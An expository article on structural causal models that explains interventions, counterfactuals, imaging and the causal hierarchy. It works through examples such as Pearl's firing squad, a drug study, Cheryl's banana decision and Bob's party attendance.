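# Actions and Counterfactuals in Causal Models, and What the Difference Means for an Agent's Own Choices

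## Causal models and the three kinds of question they answer

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system influence one another. Epidemiologists, economists, computer scientists and philosophers use such models to predict what would happen if someone changed one part of the system. Correlations between the parts are not enough on their own to predict this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field to the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed one of its most influential modern forms.

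Someone deciding what to do needs to predict what will happen if they do A, while someone looking back on a decision asks what would have happened if they had done A. Pearl's framework has a separate procedure for each question, although in everyday speech the two can seem to differ only in tense. It is not obvious which question a person about to act should ask, or when the two would favour different acts.

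### Equations, background variables and the graph

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a section for an artificial intelligence textbook, uses a garden as its example. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler both influence whether the ground is wet, and wet ground is slippery. The model has one equation for each of these five variables:

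```
Season    = U1
Rain      = f2(Season, U2)
Sprinkler = f3(Season, U3)
Wet       = f4(Rain, Sprinkler, U4)
Slippery  = f5(Wet, U5)
```

Each f is a definite rule that turns the values in the brackets into the value on the left. The U's are background variables, causes whose values come from outside the model. For instance, U4 covers every other way the ground might get wet, such as morning dew or a firefighting helicopter.

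This is an example of a structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the full standard definition. Such a model has four parts: the background variables U, the variables of interest V, one function for each variable in V, and a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables. Given the values of the background variables, the equations determine every other value, so all the uncertainty in the model is about the background. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers determinism needlessly restrictive and works with models in which the same causes can have different outcomes. The deterministic version is still the standard one, and the usual definitions of actions and counterfactuals rest on it.

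In these equations, the value on the left of the equals sign results from the values on the right, and not the other way round. Probabilities don't show this direction. Pearl points out that the same joint distribution of fire and smoke fits both a model in which fire produces smoke and a model in which smoke produces fire. But putting out the fire will stop the smoke, while clearing the smoke will not put out the fire, so choosing between the two models requires knowledge of the mechanism.

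A graph displays the same structure without the details of the functions. It has an arrow into each variable from every variable in its equation, though the background variables are usually left out. The garden graph has arrows from Season to Rain and Sprinkler, from Rain and Sprinkler to Wet, and from Wet to Slippery. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows directly into it, and its descendants are the variables it influences, directly or through intermediate causes. Wet and Slippery are descendants of Sprinkler, but Rain is not, although Rain and Sprinkler are correlated because the season influences both. The standard models also rule out loops, so no variable is among its own causes.

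### Seeing and doing

Pearl illustrates the need for all this with an imaginary exchange between a person and a computer. The person tells the computer that if the grass is wet, then it rained, and that if we break this bottle, the grass will get wet. The computer concludes that if we break this bottle, then it rained.

The chain is valid in ordinary logic, but its conclusion is absurd because the two facts use "wet" differently. The first is about what someone can infer from finding wet grass, assuming it got wet in one of the usual ways, while the second is about an act that wets the grass in a new way. Someone who has just emptied a bottle over the lawn knows why it is wet, so they learn nothing about the weather from the wet grass.

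In probability theory, P(y | x) is the probability that Y = y after one observes that X = x. Conditioning on this observation means setting aside every possibility it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The theory has no symbol of its own for the probability that Y = y after one acts to make X = x. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, a conference paper from 1994) compares someone who reads a barometer with someone who forces its needle to the same reading. If both condition on "the barometer reading is x", they must revise their expectations of a storm by the same amount, even though only the person who read the barometer has a reason to revise them.

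The remedy is a second operation, intervention, written do(x). Intervening on X means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving all the other equations and the distribution over the background variables unchanged. For example, turning the sprinkler on by hand, do(Sprinkler = ON), replaces Sprinkler = f3(Season, U3) in the garden model with Sprinkler = ON. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea to econometrics, where Trygve Haavelmo modified equations in this way in 1943 and Robert Strotz and Herman Wold named the operation "wiping out" in 1960.

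Because the new equation has no causes on its right-hand side, a change in X can affect only the descendants of X. Turning the sprinkler on affects whether the ground is wet and slippery, but not the season or the rain. Seeing the sprinkler on, however, suggests that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained.

The probabilities show where the two part. If the background variables are independent of one another, the joint probability of the five variables is a product with one factor per equation:

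P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

Under do(Sprinkler = ON) the third factor drops out, and the value ON takes the place of "sprinkler" in the fourth:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, ON) × P(slippery | wet)

The missing factor described how the sprinkler normally responds to the season. Conditioning keeps that factor, which is why the state of the sprinkler is then evidence about the season. The same reasoning applies to the bottle. Breaking it replaces the equation for Wet, and Rain is not a descendant of Wet, so P(rain | do(wet)) equals P(rain), whereas P(rain | wet) is higher.

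The notation Y_x describes what an intervention does in a single case. Y_x(u) is the value Y would take if X were x and the background variables kept their values u. We find it by replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving the equations with the background variables set to u.

In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, someone rolls two dice, U1 and U2, and an observer learns only their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is 0. Suppose instead that someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, which amounts to do(X = 2). This doesn't affect the dice, and X does not appear in the equation for Y, so Y_2(u) is still U1 − U2, which equals 0 for six of the 36 possible rolls. The probability of a zero difference is therefore 1 given the observation and 1/6 under the intervention.

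The second figure is the sum of the probabilities of all background settings u for which Y_x(u) = y. It is written P(Y_x = y) or P(y | do(x)).

### Seeing, doing and imagining

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* sorts the questions people ask of a causal model into three kinds, according to whether they involve seeing, doing, or imagining (retrospection). Seeing covers questions such as what a symptom tells me about a disease, which have the form P(y | x). Doing covers questions such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin, which have the form P(y | do(x)). Imagining covers questions such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. I have already taken the aspirin and the headache is gone, so this question concerns a course of events that did not occur. Its form is P(Y_x = y | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact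 x′ and Y was in fact y′.

The three answers can differ widely even when the questions concern the same treatment and outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Of the resistant people, 95 per cent show a certain symptom; non-resistant people never do. Physicians give a drug to 90 per cent of patients with the symptom and 10 per cent of those without it. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant survive and all the non-resistant die. Without the drug, 70 per cent of the resistant and 30 per cent of the non-resistant survive.

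If a health official made everyone take the drug, only the resistant quarter would live, so the survival rate under do(drug) is 25 per cent, compared with 40 per cent under do(no drug). In the records, however, 74 per cent of the treated patients survived, against 32 per cent of the untreated. The treated patients did better because the physicians, going by the symptom, give the drug mostly to resistant people. Treated patients make up 29 per cent of the population and resistant treated patients 21.5 per cent, so about 74 per cent of the treated are resistant and survive.

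In the model, about 2 per cent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have survived had they taken it. The drug would have saved only the resistant patients, and few of the untreated dead were resistant. To calculate this figure, we first use the known facts (no drug, death) to infer the hidden background, and then replace the equation for the drug. The official's 25 per cent required no such inference because it describes the whole population.

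A fully specified structural causal model is enough to answer all three kinds of question, but data usually are not. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* gives the example of sales records, which cannot by themselves show what will happen if a shop doubles its price, because customers may behave differently under the new price. A controlled experiment can answer that kind of question, but no experiment can treat a group of patients and then go back and observe the same patients without the treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, information about seeing is not enough to answer some questions about doing, and information about doing is not enough to answer some questions about imagining.

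### From predicting to choosing

For an agent with several options, the model supplies the probabilities and the agent supplies a utility for each outcome, a number for how good or bad it would be. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, states the rule for combining them. The expected utility of option x is

EU(x) = Σ_y P(Y_x = y) × utility(y)

and a rational agent takes the option for which this sum is highest. Since P(Y_x = y) and P(y | do(x)) are the same quantity, the rule treats each option as an intervention. The options have to be definite. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, notes that the structural definition does not cover an action of the form "set X to x1 or x2", and an agent with such a plan would have to say how the choice between the two will come about.

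The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days both probabilities are 0.1. She cannot tell whether she has the deficiency on a given day. Eating a banana adds one unit to her utility, and a migraine subtracts twenty. She must decide whether to eat a banana on her way to work.

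In this model, eating the banana does not affect the migraine. If eating it is an intervention, the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 whether she eats it or not. Her expected utility is 1 − 20 × 0.26 = −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without, so she should eat it. If she had used P(y | x) in the formula instead, she would have treated eating the banana as evidence of the deficiency. The probability of a migraine would have been about 0.65 with the banana and 0.12 without it, and the expected utilities about −12 and −2.4, so she would not have eaten it.

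Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, lists similar absurd consequences of the conditioning rule, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. For example, patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely. Pearl considers the matter settled in favour of do(x), but the conditioning rule still has defenders.

Cheryl has no observations to take into account that morning, so the action question, "what will happen if I eat it", and the counterfactual question, "what would happen if I were to eat it", lead to the same calculation. Most people who have to choose do know something about their situation, and then the notations for the two questions mean different things. In P(y | do(x), z), the fact z is observed in the world where the intervention takes place, while in P(Y_x = y | z) it is observed in the world as it actually went, with or without the intervention.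 Beckers draws a related distinction between observing a world while the model runs undisturbed and observing one after an intervention.

Both calculations replace the equation for the act and solve the equations that remain. What happens to the known facts in each, and should the difference ever change what an agent chooses?

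## Action claims: why the known facts stay in place

Pearl works through an action claim with the example of a firing squad. A court may or may not order an execution (U). The captain signals if the court gives the order (C), riflemen A and B each shoot if the captain signals, and the prisoner dies if either of them shoots (D). Every variable is true or false, and U is the only background variable:

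```
C = U
A = C
B = C
D = A or B
```

These equations allow only two courses of events. Either the court gives the order and everything else follows, or it doesn't and the prisoner lives.

Pearl's claim is that if the captain has given no signal but rifleman A shoots anyway, the prisoner will die and rifleman B will not shoot. This fits neither course of events, since A never shoots without a signal while A = C holds. To evaluate the claim, we replace A = C with A = true, keep the known fact that C is false, and solve the rest:

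```
C = U         C is false, so U is false
A = true      A shoots
B = C         B does not shoot
D = A or B    the prisoner dies
```

We remove the equation with A on the left because it describes what normally makes A shoot. A also appears in the equation for D, but we keep that one because it describes what a shot does to the prisoner, and A's disobedience doesn't change that.

Removing the equation A = C also preserves the fact that there was no signal. That equation is the only link between A's shot and its causes. While it is in place, the shot implies that the captain signalled, and therefore that B shot too, but once it is removed, nothing about the captain follows from the shot. As with the bottle and the wet grass, someone who knows that A fired on his own initiative already has an explanation for the shot.

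### Seeing A shoot and making A shoot

Suppose now that nobody knows whether the captain signalled, and that the probability of a signal is 0.7. An observer who sees A shoot can infer the signal, so P(B shoots | A shoots) = 1. If someone makes A shoot, B still shoots only if the captain signalled, so P(B shoots | do(A shoots)) = 0.7.

The difference matters to anyone who hopes to save the prisoner by jamming A's rifle. In past cases, the prisoner survived every time A held fire, but A held fire because there was no signal. If someone jams A's rifle, the prisoner still dies with probability 0.7, because B's rifle works.

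The difference between seeing A shoot and making A shoot does not depend on perfect obedience. *Counterfactual Reasoning*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, lets each rifleman occasionally disobey. Suppose each rifleman independently shoots with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.1 without one. Seeing A shoot then raises the probability that B shoots from 0.66 to about 0.86, while making A shoot leaves it at 0.66.

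### The general rule

The captain's signal survives because it is not a descendant of A's shot. In general, if Z is not a descendant of X, then

Z_x(u) = Z(u) for every u

The value of Z depends on its own equation, on the equations for its causes, and so on back to the background variables. The equation for X is not among these, so replacing it does not change Z. Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proves a version of this for any number of simultaneous interventions and checks the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Only interventions on a variable itself or on its ancestors can affect it.

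The corresponding rule for probabilities follows. The background settings u that give Z_x(u) = z are the same ones that give Z(u) = z, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z).

The rule about individual cases is stronger than the rule about probabilities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether U is true, and Z is true if exactly one of X and U is true. The probability of Z is one half whatever anyone does to X, yet in every case changing X changes Z. An agent who knows the value of Z therefore cannot assume that Z would keep that value if X changed.

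For an agent with evidence, the stronger rule has a useful consequence. If Z is an unaffected fact, Z_x and Z are the same variable, so it makes no difference whether the agent observes z in the intervened world or in the actual one:

P(y | do(x), z) = P(Y_x = y | z)

The action question and the counterfactual question can therefore come apart only when the evidence includes affected facts.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) applies the rule to a standard decision problem, the smoking lesion. Some people have a genetic lesion that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. In Sjölander's version, smoking may also cause cancer. If an outside intervention makes a person smoke, their lesion status stays the same, because smoking does not affect the lesion. We then use the same lesion status and the new smoking status to work out whether they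 get cancer.

A descendant of the variable acted on may also stay the same. In Makhija's example, B copies A, and Y is true only if A and B differ. Y is a descendant of A, but because B always copies A, Y is false whichever value someone gives A. The graph therefore identifies facts that are certain to stay the same after the act, but it cannot show that any of the others will change.

### Shifting probability between possible worlds

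Philosophers arrived at a similar operation in a different way. They give each possible world a probability, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. Conditioning on X = x takes the probability of the worlds where X is not x and divides it among all the remaining worlds, in proportion to the probability each already had.

Imaging moves probability more selectively. *Subjunctive conditional probability* (Schwarz, 2018) describes David Lewis's 1976 version, which moves all of each excluded world's probability to the most similar world where X = x. Peter Gärdenfors's 1982 version can divide an excluded world's probability among several others. This suits cases such as an untossed coin, where no fact about the actual world settles how it would have landed.

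The result then depends on which worlds count as similar, and Pearl objected in 1994 that imaging leaves this almost entirely open. He later showed that do(x) is imaging with two requirements. An excluded world's probability moves only to worlds that match it on every fact the action doesn't affect, and it is divided among those worlds in proportion to their existing probabilities.

The derivation is short. Let z stand for all the unaffected facts and y for the affected ones, and suppose the act sets X to x. The excluded worlds with facts z have a total probability of P(z) × (1 − P(x | z)). The world (x, y, z) receives the fraction P(y | x, z) of this. It already had P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z), so it ends up with

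P(z) × P(y | x, z)

This is the world's probability under do(x) when the background variables are independent of one another. P(z) is unchanged, and the factor P(x | z) has dropped out, as the sprinkler's factor did in the garden model.

The table shows the difference in numbers, using the previous section's example in which physicians gave the drug mostly to people resistant to the disease. It covers 10,000 people as they are, after conditioning on "no drug", and after imaging on "no drug". It omits the symptom that guided the physicians because the symptom makes no further difference to survival.

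| Group | As they are | Conditioning on no drug | Imaging, or do(no drug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, resistant | 2,150 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug, not resistant | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| No drug, resistant, survive | 245 | 345 | 1,750 |
| No drug, resistant, die | 105 | 148 | 750 |
| No drug, not resistant, survive | 2,025 | 2,852 | 2,250 |
| No drug, not resistant, die | 4,725 | 6,655 | 5,250 |

Imaging moves the 2,150 resistant people who took the drug into the group of resistant people who did not, where 70 per cent survive. Resistant people still make up a quarter of the population, so overall survival is 40 per cent. Conditioning spreads the same 2,150 over all the untreated, most of whom are not resistant, so the resistant share falls to 5 per cent and survival to 32 per cent.

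Pearl points out another property of interventions that justifies matching people in this way. Once we know the values of an act's direct causes, our other predictions are the same whether the act came about in the usual way or by intervention. If the model includes every confounder (every common cause of the act and the outcome), then among people with the same unaffected facts, going without the drug is no longer evidence of anything hidden.

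The formula doesn't work if X never takes the value x when the facts are z, because P(y | x, z) is then undefined. This happens in the original firing squad, where A never shoots without a signal. Huber, in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, avoids the problem by following the background variables instead. The world with no order has probability 0.3, and under do(A shoots) that probability moves to the world where there is still no order, A shoots, B does not, and the prisoner dies. The world with an order keeps its probability of 0.7. Huber proves that interventions in any model without loops amount to imaging of this kind. He adds that they also amount to conditioning, provided the evidence is that things are as they would be under the intervention, not merely that X = x.

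Imaging can also give answers where replacing an equation cannot. Pearl imagines a diner who tells a taxi driver to go to restaurant 2 or 3, but not to restaurant 1. One driver in ten takes everybody to restaurant 3. The rest normally go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. Imaging holds the driver's type fixed, so the diner ends up at restaurant 2 with probability 0.9. But an analyst who doesn't know about the two types sees only that 10 per cent of passengers go to restaurant 2 and 10 per cent to restaurant 3, and the same method then gives 0.5. Pearl takes this as a warning, since the analyst's information doesn't show how drivers behave when they have fewer options. This problem doesn't arise for a definite act such as "go to restaurant 2".

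### Editing a list of facts

Pearl objected that imaging did not settle which facts carry over into the new world. Artificial intelligence researchers had met a version of this difficulty, called the frame problem, when they tried to program robots to plan. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes an earlier system that needed an axiom for every relation an action left unchanged, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves.

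The STRIPS planner represented the robot's surroundings as a list of statements. Each action came with statements to delete and statements to add, and the program assumed that everything else remained true. If the robot went from a to b, the program deleted "the robot is at a" and added "the robot is at b". It didn't need an axiom stating that the boxes in the room stayed where they were.

Surgery on a causal model has the same default, leaving unchanged whatever the act does not influence. But in STRIPS a programmer has to list an action's effects, whereas in a causal model they follow from the equations. Nilsson and Fikes did handle some indirect effects. If the program inferred from the positions of two boxes that they were next to each other, it recorded the basis for that conclusion and stopped using it once either box moved. Pearl objects that planners of this type ignore the chains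 of events an action can trigger. For the captain's signal, a programmer would have to list both shots and the death as effects, and then list the death again as an effect of each rifleman's shot.

The program could not work out the death for itself even if the programmer added the squad's rules to the list of statements. Suppose the list says that there was no signal and that A has not shot, along with the rules that A shoots exactly when the captain signals and that the prisoner dies if either rifleman shoots. To record A's unauthorised shot, the program has to delete "A has not shot". But STRIPS deletes every statement that mentions the deleted item, so it also deletes both rules, and the death no longer follows from the shot. If the program deletes nothing, the rule linking A to the signal remains, and together with the shot it contradicts the fact that there was no signal. A causal model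 avoids both problems because each equation belongs to the variable on its left, so only A's equation has to be removed.

### A fact that only looks fixed

The rule about non-descendants is a theorem about models, so an agent who applies it to the world needs to have the arrows right. Suppose that rifleman B also shoots whenever he hears A shoot, and that whoever wrote the model didn't know this. His real equation is B = C or A. The captain has given no signal, and B is standing with his rifle lowered. Because B is a descendant of A, it is not settled that B will hold fire, though it may look as settled as the absence of a signal. If A shoots, there is still no signal, but B shoots too. If the agent doesn't know whether the captain has signaled, P(B shoots | do(A shoots)) is 1, not 0.7.

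Records of past executions would not reveal the mistake, because the equations B = C and B = (C or A) produce the same shots as long as A shoots only on a signal. The order of the shots would not reveal it either, since B may shoot after A in both models. Pearl sometimes calls the facts that an act doesn't change the act's "past", but notes that "unaffected" is the accurate word.

Someone could settle the matter by making A shoot without a signal and watching what B did, but they would need to be sure that they had intervened on A alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary conversation. Sofia believes that one quantity causes another, and predicts that setting the effect to 5 will leave the cause unchanged. Omar sets the effect to 5 and finds that the cause has changed. Sofia replies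 that he must have intervened on both, and she accepts his next attempt only because it matches her prediction.

Someone who believed that B = C could defend it in the same way. If B shot, they could say that the experimenter had startled him and so had intervened on B as well, which would sometimes be true. But if they only count an act as do(A shoots) when B's behaviour stays the same, the claim that A's shot does not affect B becomes true by definition. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, on this reading of "intervention", no experiment can refute any model that fits the passive observations. Deciding which acts count as interventions on A requires some other basis, such as an experimental protocol or background knowledge about how people handle rifles.

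Facts that an act will change can still be useful evidence. Suppose B also fires if he hears A shoot. B has not fired so far, so the captain has not signalled. If A then shoots, B will shoot too, but it will still be true that there was no signal.

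## Counterfactual claims: why the change passes through background causes

Pearl's firing squad example also supports a counterfactual claim, that the prisoner, who is dead, would still be dead if rifleman A had not shot. In the model, each rifleman shoots exactly when the captain signals, so we can infer from the death that the captain signalled and both men shot. The claim is true because B's shot would have killed the prisoner even without A's.

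For the action claim, we held fixed the known fact that there was no signal, because A's shot could not affect it. We can't hold the death fixed, because A's shot is one of its causes. If we did, the claim that the prisoner would still be dead without A's shot would be true only because we had assumed it. The same reasoning would also imply that the prisoner would still be dead if the captain had never signalled, which is false in this model because nobody would have shot.

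We can't ignore the death either, because it is our only evidence of a signal. If we ignore it, the probability of a signal goes back to 0.7, and so does the probability that the prisoner would have died without A's shot.

Pearl uses two sentences about the Kennedy assassination to show the difference between holding a fact fixed and leaving it open. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first, we take Kennedy's death as given and conclude that someone else must have killed him. In the second, we imagine history running again without Oswald shooting, which leaves open whether Kennedy dies.

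### Abduction, action and prediction

The solution is to treat the death as evidence about the background variables, then use the equations to determine whether the prisoner dies in the altered scenario. Pearl divides this into three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the background variables from the known facts. The second, action, is to replace the equation for the variable that the claim changes. The third, prediction, is to solve the new equations with the inferred background.

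In the firing squad, the only background variable is the court's order, U, and the death implies that U is true. We then replace A = C with A = false and solve:

```
U = true      inferred from the death
C = U         the captain signals
A = false     A does not shoot
B = C         B shoots
D = A or B    the prisoner dies
```

The death in the last line follows from B's shot; we did not assume it. If we instead replace C = U with C = false, U is still true, but neither rifleman shoots and the prisoner lives.

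Abduction has to come before the change. Suppose we know that A shot. In the original model, this implies that there was a signal. But if we replace A's equation with A = false before using the evidence, the evidence that A shot contradicts the new equation.

In the altered scenario, A does not shoot even though the captain still signals, which would normally make A shoot. A backtracking counterfactual would instead change earlier conditions, such as the court's order, to explain why A did not shoot. Such counterfactuals matter mainly in problems about predictors.

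The three steps also give the right answer to the action claim. If we know there was no signal, abduction gives U = false. When A is then made to shoot, the prisoner dies and B does not shoot, as before. Keeping a known fact in place is a shortcut that works when the act cannot affect that fact.

Often the known facts e are compatible with several settings of the background variables. Abduction then gives each setting u a probability, and the answer is a weighted sum:

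P(Y_x = y | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) × [Y_x(u) = y]

The square bracket equals 1 if Y would be y in setting u and 0 otherwise. P(u | e) is 0 for settings that conflict with the known facts and P(u) / P(e) for the rest.

In the drug example, learning that a patient went without the drug and died lowers the probability of resistance from 25 per cent to about 2 per cent, so the drug would have saved few of these patients. The same calculation applies to those who went without the drug and survived. Of these 2,270 people, out of 10,000, 245 were resistant, so 11 per cent would have survived with the drug and 89 per cent would have died. As Bareinboim and colleagues point out, the physicians were choosing their patients well, even though giving the drug to everyone would be a catastrophe.

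The calculation also works for unreliable riflemen. Suppose again that each shoots with probability 0.9 after a signal and 0.1 without one. The prisoner then dies with probability 0.75, and B shoots with probability 0.66. If A had held fire, the prisoner would have died only if B shot, so the probability that a dead prisoner would still have died is 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88. Before anyone knows whether the prisoner is dead, the probability of death if someone stops A from shooting is only 0.66. And P(dead | do(A holds fire), dead) is 1, because there we observe the death after stopping A.

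### Two copies of one model

A large model may have too many background settings to list one by one. The twin network, devised by Alexander Balke and Pearl, avoids the list by putting the actual and altered scenarios into a single graph. As *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) describes, every variable that has causes in the model gets a duplicate, and the duplicates influence one another just as the originals do. The background variables are not duplicated, so both copies depend on the same ones. We enter the known facts in the original copy, make the change in the duplicate, and compute the answer by ordinary conditioning.

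One example is a circuit that adds two binary digits. One gate produces the sum digit, which should be high when exactly one input is high. Another produces the carry digit, which should be high when both inputs are high. Now one input is high and the other is low, but both outputs are low, so the sum digit is wrong. Would the outputs have been right if both inputs had been high?

The background variables include the condition of each gate. Suppose that the gates fail independently and that a faulty gate always gives a low output. The wrong sum digit shows that the sum gate is faulty. With two high inputs, the sum digit should be low, so the faulty gate would have given the correct output despite the fault. The observed carry digit is low, as it should be, but it would also be low if the carry gate were faulty, so we have learned nothing about that gate. The answer is therefore the probability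 we already assigned to the carry gate working.

*Counterfactual Reasoning* describes a smaller version of the graph that duplicates only the changed variable and its descendants. If A's shot is changed, only that shot and the death need a second version. The order, the signal and B's shot are the same in both scenarios because A's shot does not affect them.

These calculations are not much harder than ordinary ones. The running time of the standard algorithms depends mainly on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely its parts connect. Han and colleagues prove that if the original graph has treewidth w, the twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. Anyone who can use the full model to predict the effects of actions can therefore usually use it to answer counterfactual questions too, but in practice people rarely have the full model.

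### Would Bob have come?

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), a conference paper from 1994, uses a party to show how much of a causal model may be needed to answer a counterfactual question. Whether Ann goes to the party influences whether Bob goes. Bob goes with probability 0.9 if Ann goes and stays away with probability 0.9 if she doesn't. Suppose neither went, and we want to know whether Bob would have gone if Ann had.

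The probability that Bob would have come tonight if Ann had been there depends on why he misses one in ten of the parties she attends. If he is sometimes unable to come, because he is ill or has a paper to finish, Balke and Pearl answer 90 per cent. If instead he is sometimes angry with Ann and does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100 per cent. An angry Bob would have come tonight because Ann stayed away, so his absence proves that he is not angry and would have come if she had.

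Whatever Bob's reasons are, on any given evening he must be in one of four states, or response types. He stays away regardless of Ann, does what she does, does the opposite, or comes regardless. Write n, s, o and r for the probabilities of these types, and assume that his type is independent of whether Ann comes. His past behaviour then gives two equations, and the probabilities must also add up to 1:

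```
s + r = 0.9            Bob comes when Ann comes
o + r = 0.1            Bob comes when Ann stays away
n + s + o + r = 1
```

The four unknowns satisfy only three equations, so one probability remains free. Choosing n fixes the others: s = 0.9 − n, o = 0.1 − n and r = n. Since no probability can be negative, n must lie between 0 and 0.1.

Tonight's facts rule out the two types that would have come without Ann. The remaining two have a total probability of n + s = 0.9, and of these only the Bob who does what Ann does would have come with her. The answer is therefore

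s / (n + s) = (0.9 − n) / 0.9

This is 1 if n = 0, and 8/9, or about 0.89, if n = 0.1. The table gives three models in this range.

| | Sometimes angry | Independent responses | Sometimes unable to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays away regardless | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Does what Ann does | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Does the opposite | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Comes regardless | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Comes if someone brings Ann | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
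| Comes if someone keeps Ann away | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Would have come tonight, had Ann | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If Bob is sometimes too ill to come, the figure is 8/9, not the 90 per cent that Balke and Pearl give. When he is ill, he stays at home whether or not Ann goes out, so his absence tonight slightly raises the probability that he is ill, from 1/10 to 1/9. The figure is exactly 90 per cent only if his absence without Ann carries no information about what he would have done with her, as in the middle column. The difference is small, but it shows that a plausible story can easily leave part of the mechanism unspecified.

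None of this matters to a host who is deciding in advance whether to persuade Ann to come, because the probability that Bob comes if she does is s + r, which is 0.9 in every model that fits his past behaviour. Experiments can't distinguish the models either, since any one evening shows what Bob does with Ann or without her, but never both. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a counterfactual distribution as a joint distribution over several worlds. Its marginals, the probabilities for each world taken separately, are the interventional distributions. Bob's marginals are 0.9 and 0.1, and many joint distributions share them.

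The range of possible answers is narrow here because Ann has a strong influence on Bob. If he comes with probability p when she comes and q when she stays away, the same reasoning puts the answer between

max(0, p − q) / (1 − q) and min(p, 1 − q) / (1 − q)

When p and q are both one half, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the data tell us nothing at all.

Bareinboim and colleagues give two medical models. In the first, the treatment does nothing, and half the patients die with or without it. In the second, half the patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Every experiment gives the same result in both models, with half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients dying. But in the first model, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway, while in the second, that patient would have survived without it.

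### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical. The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues covers the three layers of seeing, doing and imagining. Imagining collapses into doing, for a given model, if every model that gives the same probabilities under all interventions also gives the same counterfactual probabilities, so that experiments could settle every counterfactual question. Doing collapses into seeing if observations could settle every question about interventions in the same way. The theorem states that the models in which either collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, which means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability 0 of being one of them.

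The proof shows how to alter a typical model so that no experiment can detect the change. In the drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues move a probability of 0.005 from each of two background settings to two new ones. The altered model matches the original under every intervention, but the probability that a patient would survive both with the symptom and without it is 0.005 higher.

*Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the same problem in simulated physical tasks, where a counterfactual compares two actions under the same hidden disturbances. Two models can predict all the same visible movements but imply different hidden friction or contact between objects in a particular run, and so predict different results for another action in that run. A condition that matches the hidden disturbances in the two models one to one solves this problem, but predicting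 the same visible movements does not guarantee that the condition holds.

The theorem has exceptions, including models with no randomness, and even in a typical model, data can answer some counterfactual questions. For example, calculating the 0.88 for the unreliable firing squad required only two observable probabilities, P(B shoots) and P(dead), and the knowledge that A's shot influences whether the prisoner dies but not whether B shoots.

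A less obvious counterfactual in the drug example is how many of the 2,900 people who took the drug would have survived without it. An experiment would show that 4,000 of the 10,000 people survive if nobody takes it. In the records, 2,270 of the people who didn't take it survived, and an order not to take it would have changed nothing for them. The other 1,730 survivors must come from the people who did take it. So about 60 per cent of that group would have survived without the drug, compared with the 74 per cent who survived with it.

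This subtraction works because the evidence concerns only which treatment people took. It cannot show how many of the treated patients who died would have lived without the drug, because no experiment can observe the same patients both with and without treatment. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete procedure for determining whether experimental data can answer a counterfactual question and, if so, for calculating the answer.

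### Assumptions that link the two worlds

Any answer about Bob more precise than "between 8/9 and 1" needs an assumption about how his response to Ann's presence relates to his response to her absence. This is a cross-world assumption, and critics object that nobody can test it.

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, make the objection precise. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests would eventually accept it when it is true, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit. They prove that no hypothesis that would allow arbitrary counterfactual inferences from observations and experiments is verifiable, even if the tester can sample from every conceivable experiment at every stage and knows the order in time of all the variables.

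Bob's case gives an idea of why. If the probability that he came to a party Ann attended were exactly 1, experiments would settle the question, and he would certainly have come tonight. But no finite number of parties can show that a probability is exactly 1 and not 0.9999. At 0.9999, the answer is again a range, from about 0.9999 to 1, though most people would be content with one that narrow. The theorem rules out verifying the assumptions that give exact answers, but it still allows useful approximate answers.

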